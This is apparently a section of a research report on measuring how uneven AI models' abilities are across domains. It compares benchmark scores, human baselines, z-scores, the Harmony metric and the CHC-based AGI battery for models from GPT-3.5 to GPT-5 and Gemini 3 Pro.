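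The choice of test can greatly affect how large an improvement looks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the reasoning model R1 with its predecessor V3. R1 scored 2.3 points higher on MMLU, 3.8 higher on MMLU-Redux, whose questions annotators had rechecked for errors, and 8.1 higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. A domain tested with MMLU would therefore appear to have stalled compared with one tested with MMLU-Pro.

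OpenAI does break down o1's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions:

| | Biology | Chemistry | Physics | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.6% | 40.2% | 59.5% | 21.4 |
| o1 | 69.2% | 64.7% | 92.8% | 28.1 |

The spread between subjects grew, mainly because physics gained 33 points and biology fewer than 8. The gap between the best and worst subjects also grew in log-odds, from 1.3 to 2.1 (ranges and log-odds calculated here), so floors and ceilings did not cause the increase. OpenAI also found that people strongly preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer them on some natural-language tasks.

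A cleaner comparison uses one model with its reasoning turned on and off. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025) does this with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, on questions from Korean professional licensing exams. Reasoning raised the overall score from 57.3% to 65.7%. Across the 14 licences, the standard deviation of the scores rose from 6.2 to 7.1 points and their range from 20.2 to 24.2 (calculated here).

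These scores are near the middle of the scale, where floors and ceilings do little to distort the spread. But some of the tests are tiny. The percentages for one licence fit a test of 19 questions, on which the model went from 9 right answers to 13. On tests this small, sampling error alone would give a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the increase in spread could easily be chance. The result does not support the idea that reasoning evens out a profile, and it only weakly supports the opposite.

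### Harmony, a measure of evenness within a benchmark

In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) look for unevenness inside individual benchmarks in order to judge the benchmarks themselves. If one topic dominates a test, a model that is good at that topic will look better than a more well-rounded one. This can happen with ARC-Easy, a school science test in which biology questions outnumber the rest.

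They first sort a benchmark's questions into between 2 and 20 clusters. Two questions count as similar if the model's predicted probabilities for the words of the answer are similar, so each model gets its own clusters. For a benchmark with k clusters, let wᵢ be the share of questions in cluster i, aᵢ the model's accuracy on it and μ the overall accuracy. Harmony, H, is then:

Kᵢ = exp[ −((aᵢ − μ) / b)² ]

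pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σ wⱼKⱼ

H = −(1 / log k) · Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

K is 1 for a cluster whose accuracy equals the overall accuracy and drops towards 0 as the difference grows. Multiplying K by the cluster's size and rescaling gives weights p that add up to 1. The last line is the entropy of those weights, a standard measure of how evenly a total is divided, scaled so that 1 means perfectly even.

Harmony (H) is a limited measure of spread, partly because it depends on the sizes of the clusters. If a model is equally accurate on two clusters that hold 90% and 10% of the questions, H is only 0.47 (calculated here).

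The second is the constant b, which sets how far from the overall accuracy a cluster must be to count as different. Uzunoğlu and colleagues set b in proportion to the typical distance between the cluster accuracies and their median, with a minimum of 2 points, so b grows when all the gaps widen together. Three equally sized clusters with accuracies of 40%, 60% and 80% have an H of 0.98, and so do three with 57%, 60% and 63% (calculated here). Harmony therefore measures whether some clusters stand out from the others, but not how large the gaps are.

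Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 36 freely downloadable models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. They then removed questions that were very similar to others, removing more where Harmony was low. The models' accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high Harmony, but it often shifted by a statistically significant amount on those with low Harmony. This suggests that the original averages depended on the mix of questions.

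Larger models were not consistently more even. Harmony fell with size in the Qwen and Llama families and rose in Gemma and OLMo. More training data had a clearer effect. In two OLMo 2 models, Harmony dipped early in training and then rose steadily, although overall accuracy improved only slightly. A ceiling can't easily explain a change in evenness when accuracy barely changes, so this is some of the better evidence in the raw scores that a model's abilities can really become more even. But it comes from two small models during training and is not direct evidence about successive generations since GPT-3, which was not tested.

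The study's tables for five sizes of Qwen3 also show raw spread rising and then falling on a small scale. In college biology, an MMLU subject, overall accuracy climbed from 47.2% for the smallest model to 91.0% for the largest. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of three topics within it went from 5.7 points to 14.4, 16.8, 11.5 and finally 6.4 (calculated here). Each topic has only a few dozen questions, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

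In college physics, the range of scores across seven topics grew from 56.5 points for the smallest model to 88.2 for the middle one (calculated here), which suggests a more uneven profile. But Harmony rose from 0.69 to 0.77 between the same two models, which suggests the opposite.

### Easy questions that models get wrong

Subject scores can also hide a different kind of unevenness, in which a model passes difficult exams but fails questions that most people find simple. Salesforce's 2025 article *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise* tried to track this over time with SIMPLE, a set of 225 easy reasoning questions. Salesforce included a question only if it expected at least 10% of high school students to solve it with pen and paper in an hour. This was a judgement, and the article gives no scores from actual students.

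Many of the questions are familiar riddles with a twist. In one, a man must take a fox, a chicken and a sack of corn across a river, but his boat has room for all of them at once. Two reasoning models still gave the usual solution with several crossings. Another question is where Thanksgiving comes before Christmas, and the answer is "on the calendar". OpenAI's o3-mini got it wrong after 34 seconds of reasoning. At a higher effort setting, it reasoned for 49 seconds and got it right.

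Salesforce ran OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini on the SIMPLE questions and plotted the best score at each date next to results on well-known benchmarks. Models had almost reached the maximum on other school-level tests by 2023 or 2024, but SIMPLE remained the lowest-scoring of the group. Reasoning models brought an improvement of about 30%, though the article doesn't specify whether this is relative or in percentage points. Salesforce concluded that reasoning models might reduce jaggedness, but that progress on hard problems still seemed faster than progress on easy ones.

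The first conclusion has reasonable support. Reasoning helped on questions that need no specialist knowledge, so its benefits are not confined to advanced mathematics and code. But part of the narrowing was inevitable, because scores on other school-level tests were already near their ceilings and any gain on SIMPLE would bring its scores closer to theirs.

The second conclusion depends on how the two sides of the comparison were chosen. Developers replace hard benchmarks when models master them, so there is always a recent one on which scores are climbing fast. Salesforce wanted questions that people find easy but models still do poorly on, so the low scores, as with *HumanSightBench*, are partly a result of the design. They are weak evidence of how common such failures are among easy questions in general.

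More recent models do far better on at least some questions of this kind. The best models of 2026 answered the elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly in 96% to 98% of single tries. These results cannot be combined with those from SIMPLE into one trend, because *Humanity's First Exam* also includes pictures and the two tests do not share a scale. Scores this close to the ceiling also make it hard to tell which kinds of easy question remain hardest.

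## Scores measured against human test-takers

A raw test score depends on how hard the test is as well as on how good the model is, so scores from different tests can be compared only after each is set against people's results. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 58% on the semifinal of the USA Biology Olympiad, which was better than at least 99% of the people who took the test. It scored 67% on the writing section of the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, but that was better than only about 54% of test-takers.

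### Ratios, percentiles and z-scores

There are three usual ways to do this. The ratio divides the model's score by the human average. The percentile is the percentage of people who score lower than the model. The z-score, which the jaggedness index uses, counts human standard deviations from the human average. They can disagree about which of two abilities is the stronger one, as in this made-up example:

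| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 35 | 90 |
| Human average | 20 | 60 |
| Human standard deviation | 10 | 15 |
| Ratio | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| Percentile | 93rd | 90th |
| z-score | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The model does better on test A by ratio and percentile, but better on test B by z-score. Its z-score of 2.0 on test B would put it ahead of 98% of people if scores followed a bell curve, but 10% of people score higher. Real scores can be just as far from a bell curve. On ARC-AGI-1, a perfect score would beat only about two thirds of the online workers, because the rest also solved every puzzle they tried.

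Ratios between scores make sense only on a scale that starts at zero, and the quantitative section of the GRE is scored from 130 to 170. GPT-4's score of 163 is 11% higher than GPT-3.5's 147, but under the scoring formula that OpenAI used, a 163 requires nearly twice as many correct answers as a 147 (calculated here).

Percentiles stretch differences in the middle, where most people score, and compress them at the ends. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) compares the two models on a 2021 exam for plastic surgeons in training. GPT-3.5 got 51% right, which put it in the 3rd percentile, and GPT-4 got 78% right, which put it in the 97th. A perfect score would have been 22 percentage points higher than GPT-4's, but would have raised its percentile by at most three points.

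Converting percentiles to z-scores removes this distortion if human scores follow a bell curve. The 50th percentile becomes 0, the 84th becomes 1 and the 98th becomes 2.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same exams

OpenAI's report lists 34 exam results for both models and gives human percentiles for 26 of them. Many of these percentiles are ranges. For example, Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high school students take, are graded from 1 to 5, and the top grade in biology covers the 85th percentile and above. The z-scores below use the middle of each range. For Codeforces, a website for programming contests, OpenAI gives both models' percentile only as "below 5th", which is treated here as the 2.5th percentile.

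These eight exams had the largest gains in z-score (gains calculated here):

| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile | Gain in percentile points | Gain in z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology Olympiad semifinal | 31–33 | 99–100 | 67.5 | 3.0 |
| Uniform Bar Exam (for lawyers) | 10 | 90 | 80 | 2.6 |
| GRE Verbal | 63 | 99 | 36 | 2.0 |
| AP Calculus BC | 0–7 | 43–59 | 47.5 | 1.8 |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics contest) | 4–8 | 45–66 | 49.5 | 1.7 |
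| AP Macroeconomics | 33–48 | 84–100 | 51.5 | 1.6 |
| GRE Quantitative | 25 | 80 | 55 | 1.5 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 40 | 88 | 48 | 1.4 |

GRE Verbal has the third-largest gain in z-score but only the tenth-largest in percentile points, because GPT-4 ended up so close to the top.

Eight exams did not move:

- In AP Art History, Environmental Science and Psychology, GPT-3.5 already had the top grade.
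- GRE Writing, AP English Language and AP English Literature all require essays, and both models did poorly or only moderately well.
- AP World History stayed at grade 4.
- Codeforces stayed below the 5th percentile, although the model's rating rose from 260 to 392.

On the AMC 10, a contest for younger students, GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3.5. Coarse grading may explain some of the lack of improvement. A 2 in AP English Language covers the 14th to 44th percentiles, so a model could improve a good deal without its grade changing.

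From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the average z-score rose from −0.04 to 0.84, but the standard deviation barely changed, from 1.00 to 1.07 (calculated here). GPT-3.5 scored below the human median on 13 of the 26 exams and GPT-4 on only four: Codeforces, the AMC 10 and the two AP English exams. Large gains on exams where GPT-3.5 had been weak narrowed the spread of scores, but GPT-4's low scores on these four widened it.

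The small increase is too fragile to count as a trend. In percentile points, the standard deviation fell from 30.1 to 28.9. The result in z-scores also depends on how one treats the uncertain entries:

| Treatment | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of each range | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Lower end of each range | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Upper end of each range | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| Middle of each range, without Codeforces | 0.94 | 0.93 |
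| Middle of each range, GPT-4 without images | 1.00 | 1.03 |

All of these standard deviations are this report's own calculations. For the lower and upper ends, 0 is treated as the 1st percentile and 100 as the 99th, because 0 and 100 would give infinite z-scores. The last row is included because GPT-3.5 could not see pictures. In AP Statistics it often replied that it could not answer without the graph, so some of its low scores reflect missing input.

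### The bar exam dispute

The bar exam result attracted the most attention, and OpenAI gave no source for the percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the 90th percentile fits charts from the February session of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than the July candidates. He therefore compared GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 with other groups as well:

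| Comparison group | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, essays only |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 2nd | 90th | 69th |
| July candidates | 1st | 68th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 0th | 45th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out its width from the pass rate in New York. (His abstract gives the 48th percentile among those who passed, but his text and table give the 45th.)

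GPT-4's z-score on the bar exam falls from 1.28 with OpenAI's percentiles to 0.31 against first-time candidates and −0.13 against those who passed. The same answers can therefore count as a clear strength or a slight weakness, depending on the comparison group. The improvement over GPT-3.5 varies less, at 2.6 standard deviations with OpenAI's percentiles and 2.4 with first-time candidates. Even so, using first-time candidates for this one exam raises the spread of GPT-3.5's whole profile from 1.00 to 1.05 and leaves GPT-4's at 1.07, which removes most of the apparent increase in spread between the two models (calculated here).

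Martínez also questions the score. He reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, but found that the essay graders had used no official rubric, reported no training in bar exam grading and had not graded blind at first. GPT-4's multiple-choice result also depended on the prompt, rising from the 64th percentile of first-time candidates with a bare prompt to the 87th with a carefully tailored one.

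The dispute is about how GPT-4 compares with human test-takers, not whether it passed. The ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reports that the researchers who ran the test put its score at 297, well above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

### Exams taken by reasoning models

OpenAI has not published a table like this for its reasoning models, but it did update the Codeforces entry. It placed GPT-4o at the 11th percentile of human competitors, o1-preview at the 62nd and o1 at the 89th. Competitive programming, one of GPT-4's weakest areas, had become a strength of OpenAI's models within 18 months.

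The best later profile comes from Japan's university entrance exams. GMT8 Press' *Participating in the Japanese college entrance exam and achieving good results* (2026) reports that LifePrompt, an AI company in Tokyo, gave the January 2026 exams to several models, including [GPT-5.2 Thinking]().

ChatGPT averaged 97% over 15 subjects and got full marks in nine, according to IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan's university entrance exams* (2026). The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reports that its lowest score was 90%, in Japanese. Its score rose from 66% in 2024 to 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026 on the subjects that applicants to one University of Tokyo programme usually choose.

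The scores span only 10 points largely because of a ceiling effect, as nine of them are perfect. The low score in Japanese may not be a weakness compared with people, because Obunsha's *2026年共通テストの結果を総まとめ！* (2026), an educational publisher's summary of the exam, lists Japanese among the subjects that became harder and lowered the candidates' averages.

Harder exams don't necessarily solve the problem. On the University of Tokyo's own science entrance exam, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 503 out of 550, while the best human applicant scored 453, according to Gizchina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* (2026). When a model beats every test-taker in several subjects, percentiles can't show how its performance differs between them.

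Other exam results lack the human scores needed for a profile. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025), GPT-5 scored about 96% on the first level of a mock exam for financial analysts, 94% on the second, and between 72% and 74% on the two parts of the third. Without candidates' scores on the same mock exams, we cannot tell whether GPT-5 is weaker at the third level's material or that level is just harder.

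### How the choice of people changes the sign of a gap

The human baselines for GPQA Diamond, the set of very difficult science questions, differ by almost 60 points. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which collected human scores for many benchmarks, lists three. The table shows how far three models are above or below each (differences calculated here):

| Human group | Human score | GPT-4 (39%) | o1 (77.3%) | GPT-5.2 (92%) |
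|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the field, original GPQA study | 81.2% | −42 | −4 | +11 |
| Experts in the field, recruited by OpenAI | 69.7% | −31 | +8 | +22 |
| Skilled people from other fields | 21.9% | +17 | +55 | +70 |

OpenAI announced in 2024 that o1 had surpassed human experts on this test. The model scored higher than the experts OpenAI had recruited, but lower than those in the original study. GPT-5.2, whose score OpenAI published about a year later, scored higher than both groups.

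Part of the gap between experts and non-experts comes from how the Diamond questions were chosen. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts scored 65% and non-experts 34% on the full set of 448 GPQA questions. The 198 Diamond questions are mainly ones that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so the selection raised the experts' score and lowered the non-experts' score. Non-experts scored 21.9% on Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing. The selection did not use the answers of OpenAI's experts, which may be one reason they scored lower than the original experts.

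OpenAI trained a version of o1 for programming contests, and it did better than 93% of competitors on Codeforces. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, whose contestants are some of the world's best school-age programmers, it ranked at the 49th percentile.

Mixing such groups within one profile can reverse a trend. MMLU has an expert baseline of 89.8% and a baseline of 34.5% from online workers. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU and o1 scored 90.8%. The next table gives the distance between each model's MMLU and GPQA Diamond results after subtracting the human scores (calculated here, with OpenAI's experts for GPQA):

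| Baseline for MMLU | Baseline for GPQA Diamond | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Experts | 27.3 | 6.6 |
| Online workers | Experts | 82.6 | 48.7 |
| Experts | Skilled people from other fields | 20.5 | 54.4 |

Every row uses the same model scores. The gap shrinks by three quarters from GPT-4 to o1 when the human comparison group is experts on both tests, but more than doubles when it is experts on MMLU and non-experts on GPQA.

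The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab ran into a similar problem when it placed human groups and models on one scale. When it included all benchmarks, average people ranked above experts, because most of the average people's scores came from common-sense tests that are easy for people and hard for AI.

### The quality of human baselines

Wei and colleagues argued at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning that existing human baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI. They recommended a checklist for collecting and reporting baselines, and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab endorses it.

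Some of the human baselines on the Lab's own list are based on very little data. The 40% baseline for skilled non-specialists on MATH, a set of competition problems, comes from a single doctoral student in computer science. The baseline for one visual test comes from three volunteers. MMLU's makers estimated its expert score rather than measuring it. For HellaSwag, a common-sense test, the human score is based on the majority vote of five people, which is usually more accurate than one person's answer. Time limits, pay and access to tools also vary.

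*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a separate reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. It asks developers without a human baseline to explain why and offer another point of reference. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences.

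An average, even from a well-documented group, is not enough to measure spread. Calculating a z-score also requires the standard deviation across people, and a percentile requires the whole distribution. The Lab's list has one score per group, so it can be used only for ratios and simple differences.

### People are uneven too

Morris and colleagues use group averages as their baseline because individual people's abilities are uneven. One person's talent for languages and another's for mathematics largely cancel out in an average, leaving only the pattern people share.

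The human average has a z-score of 0 on every test by definition, so its scores have no spread, whereas a real person's scores vary from test to test. Comparing a model with the average therefore shows where the model differs from typical human ability, but not whether its abilities are more uneven than an individual's.

If people's scores on any two tests have a correlation of r, the z-scores in one person's profile typically have a standard deviation of about √(1 − r), which is 0.71 for a correlation of 0.5 and 1.0 for unrelated abilities (a rough calculation made for this report). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at 1.00 and 1.07, were thus about as uneven as a person whose abilities in different subjects are unrelated.

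This comparison is unreliable because different people took each exam. Reaching the 50th percentile in a Biology Olympiad semifinal is much harder than reaching it on a test for all college applicants, and such differences between groups add to the measured spread of a model's scores. If the same few hundred people took a full set of exams, researchers could measure the spread of each person's scores and see whether a model's spread falls within the normal human range.

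## Cognitive test batteries and the choice of domains

Exams leave out many mental abilities that nearly all adults have, such as recognising a familiar tune or remembering last week's conversation. A model may lack them, so a profile built from exams can miss its worst weaknesses. Researchers who want a fuller list often use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's test scores correlate. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

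### The ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses CHC theory as the basis for a test battery for AI. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult, which corresponds to 100 points on the battery. Dan Hendrycks had earlier led the work on MMLU, and his co-author Kevin McGrew is a psychologist who helped develop CHC theory.

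McGrew's list has 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones and made ten domains from the rest. They split McGrew's single ability for storing and retrieving long-term memories into two domains and combined processing speed and reaction time into one.

Each domain is worth 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Subtests within a domain often have unequal weights. In auditory processing, for instance, speech recognition is worth 4 points and rhythm 1.

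Most points depend on a pass mark. To earn the 2 points for common sense, a model must score more than 85% on a test of everyday physics and more than 80% on a test of everyday moral judgement. The 2 science points require the top grade in AP exams in any two of physics, chemistry and biology, so a model can fail the third subject and still earn both points. A model gains nothing for being far better than an educated adult, so the battery shows how far it falls short of that level in each domain, but not how far it exceeds it.

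| Domain | What it tests | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that need deduction, rule-finding or planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
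| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from one day to the next | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick reading, writing, arithmetic and reactions | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A zero does not always mean a complete lack of ability. GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning, although it had reached the 88th percentile on the LSAT. Its zero for visual processing applies to a version without image input, and OpenAI had already tested one that accepted images. The zeros for long-term memory storage better reflect a lack of ability. The subtests require a model to recall things like the main conflict in a film the user showed it last weekend, and neither model could retain such information.

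### The spread from GPT-4 to GPT-5

GPT-5's scores are more spread out than GPT-4's. With each domain scored from 0 to 100, the standard deviation rises from 26.9 to 31.3 and the range from 80 to 100. But GPT-5 is much less uneven relative to its mean score, which more than doubled, so the coefficient of variation falls from 0.99 to 0.55. These and all other calculations on the ten domains are this report's own.

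Whether the unevenness has narrowed also depends on which domains are counted. Among the first four, which are mostly about text and school learning, the standard deviation fell from 29.6 to 12.2, while among the other six it rose slightly, from 16.1 to 18.0. The overall increase comes from the gap between the two groups' averages, which grew from 30 points to 55 as the first group's average rose from 45 to 90 and the second's only from 15 to 35.

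Part of the increase also comes from the limited scale, as with the MMLU scores. Ten scores between 0 and 100 can have a standard deviation of at most about 42 if they average 27, as GPT-4's do, and about 47 if they average 57, as GPT-5's do. GPT-4's standard deviation was 64% of its maximum, and GPT-5's was 66%. If the share had stayed at 64%, the standard deviation would still have risen by about 3.4 points, compared with the actual 4.5.

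The same limit will reduce the spread in later models. GPT-5 has one point left to gain in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics combined, so nearly all further progress on this battery has to come in weaker domains. If a successor scored 3 out of 10 for memory storage and otherwise matched GPT-5, the standard deviation would drop to 26.8, almost exactly GPT-4's value.

The battery has no score for GPT-3. If it did, GPT-3's scores might have a smaller standard deviation than GPT-4's simply because more of them would be at or near zero.

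### Splitting, merging and dropping domains

The standard deviations below all come from the same published scores.

| What counts as a domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten domains | 26.9 | 31.3 |
| First four only | 29.6 | 12.2 |
| All except long-term memory storage | 26.7 | 26.2 |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged | 26.6 | 28.8 |
| All except working memory and speed | 29.9 | 32.7 |
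| Ten domains, with equal weights for the subtests in each | 25.4 | 32.9 |
| Each of the 47 subtests as its own domain | 41.5 | 45.7 |

The standard deviation rises appreciably only when long-term memory storage is included, and merging storage with retrieval, as in McGrew's list, halves the increase. The coefficient of variation is less sensitive to these choices and falls in every row.

Merging domains or averaging several tests within one usually makes a profile look smoother, because strengths and weaknesses inside a domain cancel out. Both models' 3 points for speed consist of three passes and seven failures. GPT-5's 6 points for auditory processing combine full marks for speech recognition and two thirds of the marks for voice with zeros for phonetics, rhythm and musical judgement. Treating every subtest as a separate domain reveals these differences and raises GPT-5's standard deviation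 by nearly half. (It also exaggerates them somewhat, since many subtests allow only a pass or a fail.)

Changing the subtest weights within domains can alter the trend. GPT-5's auditory processing score drops from 60% to 33% if all five subtests count equally. Weighting subtests equally in every domain makes the increase in spread from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about two thirds larger.

Domains can also overlap, so a single missing ability counts several times. A model without sight or hearing loses all 20 points for visual and auditory processing, 8 of the 10 for working memory, and some of the points for speed. Leaving speed aside, GPT-4 scored 0 of those 28 points and GPT-5 scored 12.

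Choosing tests because models fail them has a more predictable effect, which is to make the models' abilities look more uneven. A model that scores 80% in each of nine domains has a standard deviation of 0. Adding a tenth domain in which it scores 10% raises the standard deviation to 21 percentage points. If its successor scores as well in the tenth domain as in the others, the standard deviation returns to 0 and the profile looks smooth. But if researchers then replace the tenth test with another that models fail, the profile looks as jagged as before.

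CHC theory offers some protection against this because psychologists drew up its list of abilities without looking at language models. That protection does not extend to the individual questions. Hendrycks and colleagues' examples include counting the letter r in "raspberry" and deciding whether 5.11 or 5.9 is larger. The second is much like the question Karpathy used to illustrate jagged intelligence.

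### Fourati's results

Fourati applied his power means to the same ten domains, using an earlier version of the scores that gave GPT-5 a total of 58:

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 27 | 58 |
| Power mean with exponent 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 |
| Average over exponents from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

The last row shows his preferred measure, the integrated score. It is 26% of the ordinary mean for GPT-4 and 41% for GPT-5, so GPT-5 is more even for its level than GPT-4 on this measure, as it is on the coefficient of variation.

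Replacing zeros with one millionth of full marks gives GPT-5's 57-point profile a geometric mean of about 15%, and gives GPT-4, which has four zeros, a mean of 0.2%. Replacing them with one percent of full marks raises the means to about 39% and 9%. GPT-5 therefore looks 66 times as good as GPT-4 with the first constant and 4 times as good with the second, although a test with a hundred questions could not distinguish between the two constants.

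Replacing zeros with 1% would change the integrated score less, to about 12% for GPT-4 and 36% for GPT-5, still a threefold improvement. But the new scores would no longer fit one of Fourati's arguments for the measure. He notes that GPT-5's integrated score of 24% is closer than 58% to its results on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%. A score on a puzzle test depends on how hard the puzzles are, so similar percentages are weak evidence that the integrated score and ARC-AGI-2 measure the same thing.

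Fourati also applied the method to 17 benchmarks from a Google report on Gemini 3 Pro. They include science questions, coding, video and the use of long documents. He gives an integrated score only for Gemini 3 Pro (67%), but lists every benchmark result, from which the following figures are calculated for this report:

| | Mean | Lowest and highest | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
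|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2 | 0.5 and 91.5 | 29.6 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 1.6 and 90.1 | 28.6 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 1.0 and 94.0 | 30.4 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 23.4 and 95.0 | 21.6 | 0.30 |

Gemini's profile narrowed by both measures from version 2.5 to version 3, the same direction as in Morris and colleagues' two-test example. The standard deviation of the log-odds also fell, from 2.0 to 1.2, so ceiling effects don't explain the narrowing. The standard deviation of the scores still falls, from 22.2 to 10.9, when the three benchmarks on which no other model reached 30% are excluded. The largest gain was in understanding computer screens, from 11.4% to 72.7%.

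This is fairly good evidence that the unevenness narrowed between two generations, but Google chose the benchmarks for a report on its own new model. Fourati adds that a battery without continual learning or long-term memory can measure evenness only within its own scope. GPT-5.1 averages 58% on the 17 benchmarks, the same as GPT-5 on his version of the ten domains. But GPT-5.1's integrated score would be about 37% (calculated for this report), compared with 24% for GPT-5, largely because the 17 benchmarks include nothing like the memory tests on which GPT-5 scored zero.

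### Three ways to divide ability

Morris and colleagues distinguish between lists of cognitive abilities, lists of practical skills, and records of what people use AI for, which they call deployed impacts.

| Basis for the domains | Examples | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | Reasoning, memory, perception | Ten to twenty categories from established research; a natural fit for tracking progress towards AGI | May miss abilities that people lack; high scores may not translate into useful work |
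| Practical skills | Writing, coding, social skills | Easy for users to interpret; many benchmarks already exist | Full lists are unwieldy and short ones arbitrary; skills change with jobs and schools |
| Deployed uses | Tasks that customers give to models | Close to economic effects, which matter to policymakers | The value of tasks changes with time and place; the data lag behind the technology |

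Lists of practical skills can be very long. Morris and colleagues mention an American database of 232 work activities and a European one of about 14,000 skills.

Each approach is likely to affect the measured spread differently. A cognitive list gives a basic ability, such as remembering yesterday's conversation, as much weight as all of mathematics, which makes large weaknesses more visible. A list of practical skills favours the work that developers train models to do and already have benchmarks for. Records of use probably make models look more even than they are, because people stop giving a model tasks at which it keeps failing. They can also obscure a trend. If a model becomes just good enough at a new kind of task that people start using it, the records gain a weak area and the measured spread may increase, although the model has only improved.

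Researchers who start from the same theory may still choose different domains. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a measure of generality that also draws on CHC theory, but it uses only five broad domains, including a sensory and motor one, and scores each as 0, 0.5 or 1.

The choice of domains can decide whether a system counts as AGI before anyone tests it. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definitions he considered, the claim passed under one based on task performance but failed under those based on psychological testing, the efficiency of learning new skills, and levels of breadth and depth. He scored the definitions himself, and no one has yet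 repeated the exercise independently.

### Scales for the demands of a question

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate the demands of every question on 18 scales instead of assigning each benchmark to a single domain. Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much it requires at once.

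The ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. For example, one classic puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. It might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model used the written rules to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings.

Zhou and colleagues build a model's profile by running it on the questions and plotting its success against the level of demand on each scale. Each of the 18 curves gives one ability estimate. In their simplified example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4.

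This solves some of the problems with averaging benchmarks. If an exercise contains ten simple additions and counts as correct only when all ten are right, a model will fail it more often than a single addition, although the arithmetic is no harder. An ordinary benchmark would make the model look worse at arithmetic, but the separate scale for volume can account for the extra failures. The scales also have no fixed upper end, so a strong model's profile need not look flat because its scores have reached a maximum, as long as the battery includes hard enough questions.

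Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models from three families. Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models such as o1 gained most in quantitative and logical reasoning, in learning and abstraction, and, to the researchers' surprise, in understanding other minds.

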